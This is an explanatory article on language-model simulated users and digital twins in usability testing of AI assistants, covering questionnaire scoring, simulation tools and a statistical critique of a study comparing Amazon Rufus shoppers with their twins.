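# Simulated users in usability tests of AI systems: which measures they reproduce and which they miss

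## What a usability test measures and what a simulated user is

In a usability test, people try to do realistic tasks with a product while researchers watch and record the session, then ask them about the experience. Companies run these tests to find out which parts of a design cause people difficulty. A simulated user is a language model (a program that generates text, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude) that takes the participant's place. It works through the task with the product and then fills in the questionnaire a person would have been given. When the product is itself an AI assistant, the simulated user and the assistant it is testing are both language models.

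ISO's standard *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018, reviewed and kept in 2023) defines usability as the extent to which particular users, in a particular context, reach particular goals with effectiveness (accuracy and completeness), efficiency (the resources they use for the result) and satisfaction (how well the experience meets their needs and expectations). On this definition, a product's usability depends on who uses it and for what, so it matters a great deal who takes part in a test. Brooke, in *SUS*, gives the example of the Unix command line, whose two-letter commands suited computer scientists at noisy teletypes that printed ten characters a second, but suit few other people.

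### A test from start to finish

According to Nielsen's *12 Steps for Usability Testing*, a usability test is essentially watching users while they perform tasks. For example, in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use Rufus, the shopping chatbot on Amazon's website, to find the highest-resolution home office monitor they could buy for $400.

Researchers first recruit people who resemble the real customers. Nielsen considers behavior, such as how often someone shops online, far more important for this than age or income. He estimates that five participants uncover about 85% of the common problems, while a study that needs reliable statistics requires 40 or more. Researchers then write a task that gives participants a goal without telling them how to reach it. To test the design, they might ask someone to get started as a new user rather than instruct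 them to "Click the 'Create Account' button," which mostly tests whether they can read.

During the session, a facilitator reads out the task and then says as little as possible. The participant thinks aloud, saying whatever comes to mind while working. She might say that she can't tell whether "4K" and "UHD" are the same thing. Most people find this unnatural and fall silent, so after about 15 seconds the facilitator asks what they are thinking. "Was that confusing?" would be a bad prompt because it suggests the answer.

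Meanwhile, software logs what the participant does. Sun and colleagues ran their sessions remotely, using a browser extension to record clicks, typing and scrolling, and pop-ups to ask participants why they had just clicked a recommended product. The average session took under six minutes and produced about 27 logged events. Participants then filled out a questionnaire.

Design teams usually want a usability test to produce a list of problems. On Nielsen's scale, researchers rate the severity of each problem from 0 to 4, considering how many participants hit it, how badly it blocked them and whether it will keep recurring. One complaint about Rufus was that the chat shows fewer options at a time than a manual search. That problem would go on the list, probably with a rating below 4, which is reserved for catastrophic problems.

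### Four groups of measures

Even one short session yields several kinds of evidence.

| Group | What it covers | The monitor session |
|---|---|---|
| Structural measure | A count or outcome from the log | The shopper sent two messages and put a monitor in the cart |
| Choice measure | What the user picked | A 27-inch LG model with 4K resolution |
| Interaction strategy | How the user got there: order of actions, breadth of search, wording, questions, reaction to errors | She stated her budget at once, opened one product, read its reviews and looked no further |
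| Self-report measure | What the user says of the experience, in ratings or comments | 5 out of 5 for satisfaction with the monitor, 3 out of 5 for trust, and a remark about too few options |

Two sessions can have identical structural measures and still be very different. Another shopper might also send two messages and fill the cart, but choose a different monitor, open six product pages first, and be in a bad mood.

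The groups overlap slightly. The number of products a shopper opens is a count taken straight from the log, but it belongs with interaction strategy because it shows how widely she searched. Choice needs its own group because shopping has no single right answer. Dozens of monitors would satisfy the task, and a researcher who checks only that the shopper bought one learns nothing about her taste. Usability specialists more often divide measures into what users do and what they feel. The first three groups then all count as behavior, so a claim that simulated users "behave like people" could be based on any one of them.

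### Rating scales and the System Usability Scale

Most self-report measures are rating scales. The participant reads a statement, such as "I trust the responses provided by Rufus", and marks a point from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some scales have more points. The Single Ease Question, which people answer right after a task, has seven, from very difficult to very easy. Researchers usually average the answers, which assumes, mostly for convenience, that the step from 2 to 3 is equal to the step from 4 to 5.

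The System Usability Scale, or SUS, is a widely used questionnaire of this type. Brooke devised it in the 1980s at the computer maker Digital Equipment, where test sessions lasted about half an hour, so the questionnaire had to be short. Twenty colleagues rated two programs, one very easy to use and one nearly impossible, against 50 candidate statements. Brooke's team kept ten statements that correlated strongly with each other. They alternate between positive and negative so that respondents have to read each one before answering.

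The scoring rule brings the two kinds into line. A positive statement contributes the rating minus 1, and a negative statement contributes 5 minus the rating, so each is worth 0 to 4 points. The sum, multiplied by 2.5, gives a score from 0 to 100. Here is a made-up set of answers from the monitor shopper, with the statements in shortened form:

| Statement | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Would like to use it often | 4 | 3 |
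| 2. Needlessly complex | 2 | 3 |
| 3. Easy to use | 4 | 3 |
| 4. Would need technical help | 1 | 4 |
| 5. Functions fit together well | 3 | 2 |
| 6. Too inconsistent | 3 | 2 |
| 7. Most people would learn it quickly | 4 | 3 |
| 8. Cumbersome | 2 | 3 |
| 9. Felt confident using it | 3 | 2 |
| 10. Had a lot to learn first | 2 | 3 |

The points add up to 28, and 28 × 2.5 gives a score of 70, which is not a percentage. The average across many products is about 68, so Rufus would have scored close to average. Brooke admits that the range of 0 to 100 was a marketing decision, since managers grasped it faster than a range of 10 to 50. Alternating positive and negative statements also limits the score of someone who agrees with everything without reading. Ticking "strongly agree" ten times earns 20 points from the positive statements and none from the negative ones, for a score of 50.

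A low score on the System Usability Scale (SUS) doesn't show what went wrong. SUS scores also correlate only modestly with task performance. People sometimes complete a task but still complain about the system, or fail and blame themselves. A simulated user that gave high ratings after every completed task and low ratings after every failure would therefore be a poor copy of a human respondent, even if its ratings looked sensible.

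A language model can fill in the System Usability Scale (SUS) questionnaire. In *Avenir-UX* (Tan, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user tried to check permit availability on Recreation.gov, thought aloud in text as it went, and gave answers that produced a SUS score of 55. Without a human score for the same task, we can't check whether that score is accurate.

### Why AI assistants are hard to test

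A conventional website shows every participant much the same pages, but Sun and colleagues point out that an AI assistant's replies are non-deterministic, so the same request can produce different answers. When a shopper gets a bad recommendation, one session isn't enough to tell whether the cause was a flaw in the design or chance.

Participants also take different paths. One opens with a budget, another with a question about screen sizes, and the assistant adapts to each, so their conversations are quite different by the third message. This undermines the usual practice of ranking problems by how many participants ran into them, because participants did not all have the chance to run into the same problems.

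Studies with people are also slow. They take weeks to plan, recruit for and analyze, while companies can release new features weekly or even daily, so the assistant may have been replaced by the time the report is ready. Other methods help only partly. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, note that logs of past use cover only the version that was running when the company collected them. A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions to different live customers, give some of those customers the worse version. Simulated users are appealing because they cost little, are always available and can repeat the same task a thousand times.

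### What counts as a simulated user

Balog and Zhai define the goal of user simulation as an agent that can produce every action a specific user might take when attempting a specific task with a specific system. The ISO definition of usability also leaves roughly these three things to be specified. Researchers specify the user by giving the model a persona, which describes a person's demographics, habits and preferences. One example from Sun and colleagues is a 34-year-old professional who likes eco-friendly products under $400, needs a monitor for a home office and cares about display quality and customer reviews. If the persona draws on one participant's data, the simulated user is that participant's digital twin. The model reads the current page, picks an action, receives the result and picks the next action.

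A simulated user has to interact with a product, and its actions shape what it later rates. If it asks Rufus questions that no human shopper would ask, its satisfaction score describes a conversation that people don't have. Two similar uses of language models don't involve this interaction. In one, a model grades a completed answer or transcript, which it can't change. In the other, a model answers survey questions as if it were a certain kind of person, without having used any product. The terms in the literature don't always reflect these differences. Sun and colleagues call their simulation "Agent-as-a-Judge", although their models did the shopping themselves.

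A simulated user doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Balog and Zhai compare simulation to search engine testing, where researchers have long used collections in which many relevant documents are unlabeled. The missing labels distort the engines' absolute scores but mostly don't change their ranking. A simulated user could likewise misestimate how satisfied people are and still correctly predict which of two assistants they prefer, but that prediction has to be checked separately.

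### Matching an average and matching a person

Suppose four shoppers rate their satisfaction 5, 5, 3 and 3, and their digital twins answer 3, 3, 5 and 5. Both groups average 4 and contain the same mix of ratings, but every twin's answer is two points away from its own shopper's. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that randomly reassigning simulated answers to people leaves the average and the distribution unchanged but removes all information about individuals.

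The reverse can also happen. Twins that answered 4, 4, 2 and 2 would put the average a full point too low but would correctly identify which shoppers were less happy. This error is much less serious because a modest number of human ratings would reveal the constant shift and let researchers correct it. That kind of correction can't supply information about individuals that the twins' answers never contained.

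Accuracy figures can obscure whether a twin matches a particular person or only people in general. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a study of twins that answered survey questions, reports an accuracy of 0.748 for individual answers, compared with 0.629 for random guessing and 0.746 for twins with only demographic information. The average correlation between a twin's answers and its person's was about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect linear match and 0 no linear relation. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that on personality questionnaires, models in many setups stayed close to what people in general would answer, and that low average error did not prove they had captured any particular person. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) reports that twins built from rich personal data still vary less in their answers than people do.

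Simulated users that match real shoppers only on average are enough to estimate how many shoppers will finish the monitor task, but not to learn which shoppers will give up and why those ones.

### "No significant difference" and "shown to be equivalent"

Studies that compare simulated users with people often report no significant difference on some measure. This result alone does not establish that the two groups match. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference, and by convention a p-value below 0.05 counts as surprising enough. A higher value can mean that the groups are alike, or that the study was too small or the data too noisy to tell. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, observes that researchers often wrongly conclude from such a result that there is no effect.

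To support a claim of similarity, researchers can run an equivalence test. They decide, preferably before seeing the data, how large a difference would matter, then test whether they can rule out a difference beyond that bound in either direction. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes a shortcut that gives the same result, which is to check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the bounds. In the paper's example, two small groups have heart rates that don't differ significantly (p = 0.28), but the data can't rule out a gap of more than three beats per minute, so the result is inconclusive.

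The same check works on the shopping sessions. Sun and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of messages per session, which averaged 1.9 for people and 2.1 for their digital twins. They did not report an equivalence test, but their averages and standard deviations allow a rough one. If the 80 sessions on each side count as independent (they aren't quite, since each person did two tasks), the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −0.1 to 0.53 messages. The twins pass with a bound of one message either way, which is generous when the average human session has fewer than two, but narrowly fail with a bound of half a message.

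## How simulated users are built and run

A language model only produces text, so to simulate a shopper, researchers need software that turns the web page into something the model can read and turns the model's answer into a click. This software and the instructions in it determine much of what a simulated user does, so any comparison with people partly tests those design decisions.

### UXAgent, step by step

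UXAgent is an open-source system that sends simulated users through websites. Lu, Huang and colleagues introduced it in a short paper and described it more fully in a longer one, both titled *UXAgent* (2025). They meant it for trial runs, in which a researcher tests a study plan on simulated users before running it with real participants.

The researcher first writes one example persona and specifies the mix of people she wants, such as 10% with low incomes. A persona generator draws an age, gender and income from that mix and prompts a language model to write a matching persona. Each prompt includes a randomly chosen earlier persona as the example, since reusing the same one would encourage near copies.

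The simulated user then receives its persona, an intent such as "buy a jacket", and a browser. It works in a loop. A perception module describes the page in sentences, a planning module writes or updates a numbered plan and marks the next step, and an action module turns that step into a browser command. The loop then repeats on the changed page. Meanwhile, a slower loop writes reflections on the session so far, along with stray thoughts that imitate a wandering mind.

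All of this text goes into a store of memories, which soon becomes too long to reread at every step. UXAgent therefore ranks the memories and retrieves the best ones:

score = (w₁ × importance + w₂ × relevance + w₃ × recency) × w₄

Importance is a language model's rating of how much a memory matters to the intent. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. Recency is e^(−k × age). Lu and colleagues chose k = 1 after trial runs, so a memory keeps about 37% of its recency score after one unit of time and 14% after two. The last weight depends on the type of memory. The fast loop gives more weight to recency, and the slow loop gives more weight to relevance.

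The browser connector sits between the model and the website. It simplifies the page's HTML, keeping text, links, buttons and input fields but dropping styling and scripts. Hand-written rules can add labels, so that "4.2" becomes "Rating: 4.2 out of 5 stars". Each element gets a name that shows its place on the page, such as product.add_to_cart. The model has six actions: click, type, type and submit, clear a field, go back, and end the session.

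Here is one made-up turn for the monitor shopper, who has just asked Rufus for a high-resolution screen under $400:

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Simplified page | A reply from Rufus with links to two monitors |
| Observation | "Rufus recommends a 27-inch LG monitor with 4K resolution for $379, rated 4.6 out of 5 stars." |
| Plan | 1. Ask Rufus for monitors. 2. (next) Open the LG monitor and read its reviews. 3. If they are good, add it to the cart. |
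| Action | Click rufus.reply.lg_27_4k |
| New observation | "The product page lists the price as $419." |
| Revised plan | 3. (next) Go back and ask Rufus for another 4K monitor under $400. |

After the session, the researcher has a log of actions, the final outcome and all the stored reasoning, and can replay the session in the browser. She can also open a chat to interview the simulated user, give it a usability questionnaire or show it a picture of a planned design. A language model generates the replies, using the persona and the session's memories as input.

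Lu and colleagues gave 60 personas a jacket-shopping task in WebArena, an imitation web shop that researchers use for testing. Forty-five bought a jacket, for $57.50 on average. Sessions averaged 9.26 actions at about 8 seconds each, or well under two minutes in total. Average spending was highest in the top income group, at $75.34, but the poorest group spent more ($28.41) than the one above it ($15.99). With only 12 personas per group, that could easily be noise. The study included no human shoppers for comparison.

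UXAgent's prompts also prescribe some of the behavior that a researcher might want to measure. The planning prompt includes instructions to use short search terms and leave out size and color. The perception prompt includes an instruction to record every detail, although people skim. If UXAgent's searches were as short as human ones, that would be partly because of the prompt.

### Customers, paired models and screenshots

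In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the simulated customer only exchanges messages with the assistant, so it needs no browser. A hidden instruction specifies who the customer is and what it wants. In one example, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one, she prefers whichever saves the most money. She is also described as in debt, sad and "very brief".

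The assistant has to get this information from the customer in conversation, and the customer can't see the assistant's database lookups. The customer sends a stop signal when its request is settled. Software then checks whether the database matches the one correct outcome and whether the assistant's messages contained the required figures. Yao and colleagues revised each instruction over repeated trial conversations until it allowed only one outcome. Having a single outcome makes scoring quick and objective, but it leaves the customer no real choice, since anyone who follows Mei's instruction should end up returning the water bottle.

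SimUser, a 2024 tool for testing mobile apps, used one language model to play the user and another to play the app. The app model described a screen, the user model responded with what the user had expected and would tap, and the app model described the result. SimUser's developers separated the roles because a single model tended to confuse them. A designer could try out an early prototype this way, but *UXAgent* points out that a simulated app limits what the test can reveal about a real one. For example, a button that takes four seconds to respond in the real app may respond instantly in the simulated one.

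Avenir-UX, which Tan and colleagues published in April 2026, works from screenshots. The software numbers every clickable element, and the model picks where to click. Avenir-UX also reads the page's code and keeps a checklist of subgoals. It can search the web for advice on the task, which gives it knowledge that a first-time visitor may lack. After every step, it rates ease, speed, clarity and its own confidence from 1 to 7.

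On Recreation.gov, the ease ratings fell from 7 to 1 when a clearly visible date control failed to respond. Tan and colleagues blame the website, but the automation software could have failed to operate the control. In its spoken-style complaint, the simulated user mentioned a "DOM element". Few campers would use this programmer's term for a component of a web page.

### Prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning

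The cheapest way to shape a simulated user's behavior is to describe it in the prompt, the written instructions given to the model. This requires no human data or training, and a new persona takes minutes to write. The running cost is what the provider charges for the model's text. Yao and colleagues paid about $0.23 per retail task to have GPT-4 simulate the customer.

It is hard to make a simulated user show the right amount of a trait. The prompt in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) mentions that people make typos and find typing an effort, but includes a warning not to overdo it. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) shows why such a warning is needed. Without instructions about style, models wrote polished, formal messages. When told to be an emotional customer, they exaggerated, even adding stage directions such as "sniffling". The same instruction also produced very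 different behavior in different models.

To fix this, Zhu and colleagues added examples from real people. They took conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT, and had a language model write a profile of each person's habits. One profile includes an instruction to use "hmm" when hesitating, followed by the person's own "hmm i think the older people". The quotation shows how far to take the habit. With these profiles, simulated users matched the original person's writing style in 26% of 600 conversations, up from 6%. GPT-4o judged the matches, so these figures are only indirect evidence of what a human reader would think.

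With retrieval, software searches a store of human conversations before each message and adds those most like the current one to the prompt as examples. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) gave their simulated clothes shoppers the three most similar conversations, and also built prompted and fine-tuned versions. Retrieval needs no training, so a team can switch to a newer model in an afternoon. But the examples make every prompt longer and more expensive, and a company launching a new kind of product may have no relevant conversations to retrieve.

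Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on new examples. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model called UserLM to write the human's side of a conversation, whereas chatbots normally learn to write the assistant's. UserLM learned from 343,951 WildChat conversations to predict the person's next message from the conversation so far and a summary of their goal. It also learned to end each conversation with a special marker.

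The goal summaries had to be vague because the model repeated them when they contained every detail. Without a goal, researchers couldn't direct it to a task. Training the larger version, with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), took 227 hours on four graphics processors, or nine and a half days on hardware that a university lab might own. The human data is the larger expense, but Naous and colleagues got theirs for free because WildChat already existed.

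UserLM learned to write chat messages from WildChat, but that data could not prepare it to browse a shop or fill in a satisfaction scale. It represents a broad population of ChatGPT users and has no personas for particular groups. Its successor, UserLM-2.0, repeats information about as often as people do but is still wordier than they are, according to *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026).

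### Which measures a design leaves open to comparison

Some comparisons with people are impossible, or nearly meaningless, because of how the simulated user works.

| Design | Input | Actions | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| UXAgent | Simplified page text | Six browser actions | Interview or questionnaire |
| τ-bench | Chat messages | Chat messages | None in the original |
| SimUser | Descriptions of screens | Gestures, described in text | Comments on usability |
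| Avenir-UX | Numbered screenshots and page code | Browser actions | Ratings after each step, SUS at the end |

Simulated users that receive a page only as text can't judge its appearance. UXAgent can't detect pale gray text on a white background, and its 45 simulated jacket buyers couldn't see the jackets. People choose clothes largely by looking at them, so a difference in choices would be hard to interpret.

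The actions available to a simulated user matter just as much. A simulated customer that can only chat cannot open product pages, so its breadth of search can't be compared with a person's. Simple action counts can also mislead, because UXAgent has no scroll action and types and submits a query in a single step. Its logs will therefore be shorter than those of people whose scrolling and typing the software records separately. Time on task, a standard measure in usability testing, can't be compared either, since UXAgent's 8 seconds per action mostly reflects computing speed.

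Sampling temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. Yao and colleagues set it to 1.0 for the simulated customer and 0.0 for the assistant, so that the same instruction would lead to varied conversations. Near zero, repeated runs are almost the same, so researchers can't compare their spread with the spread among people. But raising the temperature only makes one simulated person less predictable, and doesn't add the differences in taste found in a varied group of human participants.

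An assigned goal also affects outcomes. UXAgent's simulated shoppers were told to buy a jacket, so their purchase rate of 75% could be compared with that of human participants given the same instruction, but not with that of ordinary shop visitors, many of whom are just looking.

Finally, a simulated user can only abandon a task if the design allows it. UXAgent's simulated shoppers can end the session when the goal seems out of reach, and 15 of the 60 left without buying anything. The prompt in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* has the model decide before each new message whether the user wishes to stop. The prompt in *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) allows an ending once the goal is met or the conversation has reached a natural conclusion, but doesn't mention losing patience. Permission alone may not be enough, since Naous and colleagues told prompted models that they could end the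 conversation once their goal was met, and the models still rarely stopped where people had. If simulated users persist where people would quit, completion rates will be too high.

Researchers can add a missing measure later. For τ-bench, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) added a questionnaire that both people and simulated users answered after the session.

### How far the practice has spread

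By 2026, AI assistants were routinely tested with simulated customers. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes τ-bench as widely adopted, and newer benchmarks such as *T1-Bench* (2026) also pair the assistant with a model prompted to act as a customer. Products are also tested with simulated users before launch, when little real data exists. *From Business Metrics to Behavioral Personas*, by Zhang, Ling and colleagues, proposes building personas for these tests from a company's operating figures.

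The most ambitious project is MatrAIx, an open-source platform whose paper appeared in August 2026. Its *Simulate Before Reality* website advertises a "live population" of 8.3 billion agents. Imperatrice (2026) repeated the figure in the French press, in *Ces chercheurs ont créé 8,3 milliards d’humains virtuels pour tester des produits*, and presented the agents as virtual humans who can try out products. The project's data page makes a more limited claim, describing simulation as a tool for exploration and not a replacement for real people.

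*MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of 8.3 billion records, roughly one for every person on Earth. A record becomes an agent only when someone pairs it with a language model and gives it a task. Each record has up to 1,290 attributes. For synthetic records, software draws the attributes in order, so that education depends on age, and English proficiency depends on first language and region. The software also rejects impossible combinations.

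About a million records are public. Some 600,000 of them come from material about real people, more than half of it Wikipedia biographies, so notable people are heavily represented. Only 355 come from the project's own volunteers. The platform also offers 1,010 test tasks, nearly all of them surveys or chatbot conversations. Li and colleagues ran eight of these tasks, with 18,189 trials in total.

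In the main result, simulated users followed their personas in 366 of 400 trials, or 91.5%. The trials covered style, such as emoji, politeness and comments in code. Claude Opus 4.8 played the personas and also judged whether it had succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in about 79% of trials, and failed all 20 times when the persona called for long, rambling answers.

In a separate check of the descriptions' quality, six people rated how well 100 of the records fitted their source material, giving an average score of 4.1 out of 5. No human participants did the eight tasks, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that their simulated users withhold information, push back or give up as people do.

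The choice of model could also have a much larger effect than the personas. On one product page, the share of simulated users who picked a paid plan ranged from 23.2% to 93.9% across three models playing the same personas. A company that ran only one model would have had a precise-looking forecast and no sign that another model would reverse it. Li and colleagues advise treating such results as hypotheses and checking them with people on the same task.

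## People and their digital twins using the same shopping assistant

Sun and colleagues ran such a check on Rufus, in the study that the monitor example comes from. Forty people each did two shopping tasks with the assistant, and then their 40 digital twins repeated the same tasks, for a total of 80 human sessions and 80 twin sessions. Because each twin has its own human counterpart, the study can in principle show whether a twin behaves like that person or like shoppers in general.

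### How the study worked

Sun and colleagues recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 40 completed the study. These 22 women and 18 men lived in the United States and had all shopped online before. They were aged 21 to 59, so the study did not cover shoppers aged 60 or older.

The participants first spent about 15 minutes on a survey covering income, education and shopping habits. They rated statements such as "I shop quickly, buying the first product or brand that seems good enough." They also rated themselves on 50 short personality statements and reported how confident they felt about choosing a monitor, a chair, an outfit and a jacket. Finally, they described themselves and their daily routine in three sentences each.

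One group of participants shopped for a monitor under $400 and an outfit for a summer wedding with a green theme. The other shopped for an $800 ergonomic chair and a waterproof hiking jacket. The clothes had a budget of $200. In the clothing tasks, participants could leave the cart empty if nothing appealed to them, but in the monitor and chair tasks they were told to pick one. Nobody paid for or received anything, so an item in the cart shows only that the shopper claimed to want it.

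The browser extension and its pop-ups recorded what people did and why. After each task, participants rated their satisfaction with the product from 1 to 5 and their agreement with 13 statements about Rufus. They then answered two open questions, one about a time when the assistant had been especially helpful or frustrating and one about future shopping habits.

The twins ran on UXAgent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet choosing each action at a low sampling temperature of 0.2. After each task, the model answered the same questionnaire, using its persona and the log of its session. Sun and colleagues caution that another model could match people better or worse, and much stronger models have appeared since the study.

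Sun and colleagues based the personas on survey answers as well as the logs and feedback from the human shopping sessions, from which they inferred, for example, how much each person cared about price or relied on comparing products. A twin's prompt may therefore have included hints about the session it was supposed to reproduce. Such hints would make a match easier to achieve, so a match is weaker evidence that the twins are accurate, while a mismatch is a more serious failure.

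These are the main averages per session, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Measure | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to Rufus | 1.9 (1.2) | 2.1 (1.3) |
| All logged events or actions | 27.3 (11.8) | 10.3 (5.2) |
| Clicks | 11.7 (5.3) | 5.6 (3.7) |
| Recommended products clicked | 1.2 (1.0) | 1.9 (1.3) |
| Related questions clicked | 0.13 (0.7) | 0.78 (0.8) |
| Words in the first message | 14.8 (4.7) | 7.8 (2.3) |
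| Characters in all messages | 120 (60) | 218 (123) |
| Satisfaction with the product, 1 to 5 | 4.5 (0.91) | 3.97 (0.59) |

### Purchases and message counts

Sun and colleagues conclude that the twins matched people on structural measures, citing task completion, the decision to buy and the length of the conversation. The evidence for the first two is an F1 score of 0.9.

F1 combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the twins' purchases where the human counterpart also bought something. Recall is the share of the people's purchases where the twin also bought something. The formula is

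F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for perfect agreement and falls quickly if either precision or recall is low. Suppose ten people buy a jacket. Eight of their twins also buy one, and so do two twins whose human counterparts did not. Precision and recall are then both 8/10, so F1 is 0.8.

In the Rufus study, all participants bought something. The paper states in one place that their digital twins added a product to the cart in 76 of 80 sessions, and in another that they did so in every session. With 76 purchases, precision is 1, recall is 0.95 and F1 is 0.97. With 80, F1 is 1, so neither count gives the reported 0.9. One possible explanation is that Sun and colleagues calculated F1 only for the 40 clothing sessions, where shoppers could decline to buy, and that all four refusals happened there. Recall would then be 36/40 and F1 would be 0.947, which rounds to 0.9.

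Whichever figure is right, the F1 score isn't very informative, because every person bought something. A script that always clicked "Add to Cart" would score 1, higher than the twins. Researchers can only test whether twins identify shoppers who leave without buying if some people in the study do so.

The message counts, which did not differ significantly, are also less informative than they look. A 95% interval for the gap of 0.2 messages is a little wider than the 90% interval in the earlier equivalence check:

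standard error = √(1.2²/80 + 1.3²/80) = √0.0391 ≈ 0.20

interval = 0.2 ± 1.96 × 0.20 ≈ −0.2 to +0.6

So the data are compatible with twins sending anywhere from about 10% fewer messages than people to about 30% more. This calculation again treats the 80 sessions on each side as independent. In the worst case, where a person's second session merely repeats the first, there are only 40 independent observations per side and the interval widens to about −0.35 to +0.75. Comparing each person with their own twin would narrow the interval if talkative people had talkative twins, but Sun and colleagues don't report whether that was the case.

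Message counts also had very little room to differ. The tasks required participants to use Rufus, so nearly everyone had to send at least one message, and most sent one or two. A script that sent exactly two messages in every session, whichever participant it was simulating, would average 0.1 more than the humans, with a standard error of about 0.13. A significance test would find no difference, so the script would pass the same test as the twins despite having no variation at all.

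Comparing tasks would be a more demanding test of the twins, but the results don't break down their messages by task. People sent slightly more messages when shopping for clothes (2.1) than for a monitor or chair (1.8), though a gap this small could be chance. The same pattern in the twins would be some evidence that they react to the kind of purchase as people do.

Other counts from the same logs differed a lot. People averaged 27.3 logged events and twins 10.3, partly because UXAgent has a shorter list of possible actions. Clicks are a fairer comparison because both groups could make them, and people clicked about twice as often. The 95% interval for that difference, calculated as above, is 4.7 to 7.5 clicks. The claim of structural alignment therefore holds for purchases, which the tasks nearly required, and for message counts, which could hardly differ, but not for clicks, which had the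 most room to vary.

### What ended up in the cart

Participant 18, a 35-year-old woman with a full-time job, chose a 27-inch 4K monitor from LG. Her twin chose a 4K monitor from MSI. Sun and colleagues count this pair as a mismatch, and nearly all the others were mismatches too. Person and twin picked exactly the same product in 1.3% of cases, which is one pair out of 80. (The discussion section rounds it to 2%.)

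The 1.3% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two people would pick the same product. Amazon sells many monitors, and a buyer may hardly care which of two similar ones she gets. Bhatia (2026) treats the figure as damning, concluding "Different people, different products" in *What 40 real shoppers and their AI doubles revealed*, an article based on an interview with Dakuo Wang, one of the study's co-authors.

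The study's own numbers allow a rough estimate of that baseline. Sun and colleagues report that 23% of the human picks were duplicates, which presumably means that someone else in the study chose the same product. That is about 18 of 80 picks. Suppose 20 people did each of the four tasks:

- Each task has 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 possible pairs of people, so there are 760 pairs in all.
- If the 18 duplicate picks came from nine pairs of shoppers, two people with the same task matched in 9 of 760 cases, or 1.2%.
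- If they came from six groups of three, there were 18 matching pairs, or 2.4%.

Larger groups would raise the figure further. On this estimate, a twin matched its own person about as often as a stranger with the same task would have, or somewhat less often, so there is no sign that the personal data helped. The 1.3% match rate is also no evidence that the twins chose differently from how humans would, because two humans may agree just as rarely. One match in 80 is weak evidence for either conclusion, since the 95% interval runs from almost zero to nearly 7%.

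Researchers could get a better baseline by comparing each twin's pick with those of all the other people who did the same task. If the match rate stayed the same, the personas made no difference to what the twins bought. Running some twins with a blank persona would be a similar test, but Sun and colleagues did neither.

The other missing number is how often one person would make the same choice twice. Someone who repeated the monitor task a week later might well choose a different monitor. If people repeated their own choice only 10% of the time, a perfect twin would match them about 10% of the time, and a score of 1.3% would have to be compared with 10% instead of 100%.

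Rufus lowers this ceiling because its replies vary from one session to the next, so a twin may never have seen the monitor that its person bought. Personalization could widen the gap. Amazon says the assistant, called Alexa for Shopping since May 2026, now bases its suggestions on each customer's shopping activity. This describes a later version than the one in the study, but if Rufus already did some of this in 2025, a person with years of orders on her account and a twin with a new account would have received different recommendations for the same request. The mismatch would then be due more to the difference between their accounts than to the twin.

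Requiring an exact match is also strict. The task was to find the highest resolution available under $400, and Participant 18 and her twin ended up with different products that were both 4K. Comparing price, brand and main features would distinguish near misses like this one from cases where the twin bought something its person would have hated.

The comparison of duplicates avoids this baseline problem because the human figure is the baseline. Duplicates made up 45% of the twins' picks, compared with 23% of people's. Sun and colleagues say the twins converged "slightly more often", but the rate was about double. Some convergence is unsurprising, since one model at a low temperature made all the twins' choices. A company that used these twins to forecast which products Rufus would sell would probably overestimate sales of a few favorites and underestimate sales of everything else.

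So the twins failed to reproduce people's choices, both individually and as a group. In other settings, digital twins have done better as a group. Wang and Siu (2026), in *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, interviewed office workers about how they work, built a simulated version of each, and asked both to evaluate ideas for new AI products. The simulated workers reproduced the distribution of opinions but not those of the individual workers they were based on. But evaluating an idea is an easier test because it has a fixed set of answers and involves no shopping.

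More personal detail may not solve the problem. Columbia University's DAPLab research group built over 2,000 digital twins and compared them with people in 19 areas. It found that richer persona descriptions made the twins' answers more politically progressive and less representative of the group.

### The route to the purchase

People and twins usually opened the conversation by telling Rufus what they wanted and how much they could spend. To measure how similar these first messages were, Sun and colleagues converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.49.

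Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the openings were similar, but again there is no baseline. Everyone had read the same instructions, so two strangers would probably also both mention a monitor and $400. The standard deviation was 0.32, so some pairs were nearly identical and others had little in common. On this point, the paper is also hard to reconcile with Bhatia's account, in which people's opening questions were vague and often left even the type of product unclear.

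The twins' first messages were about half as long as people's (7.8 words versus 14.8). UXAgent's instructions call for short search terms, which may fully explain the difference. Over the full session, the twins wrote nearly twice as much text as people did in about the same number of messages, so their later messages must have been much longer than their first.

The twins also clicked more of the products that Rufus recommended than people did (1.9 against 1.2), and six times as many of the related questions it offered. Sun and colleagues interpret this as the twins exploring broadly and exhaustively while people focus on a few options. There are two reasons to be careful with that interpretation.

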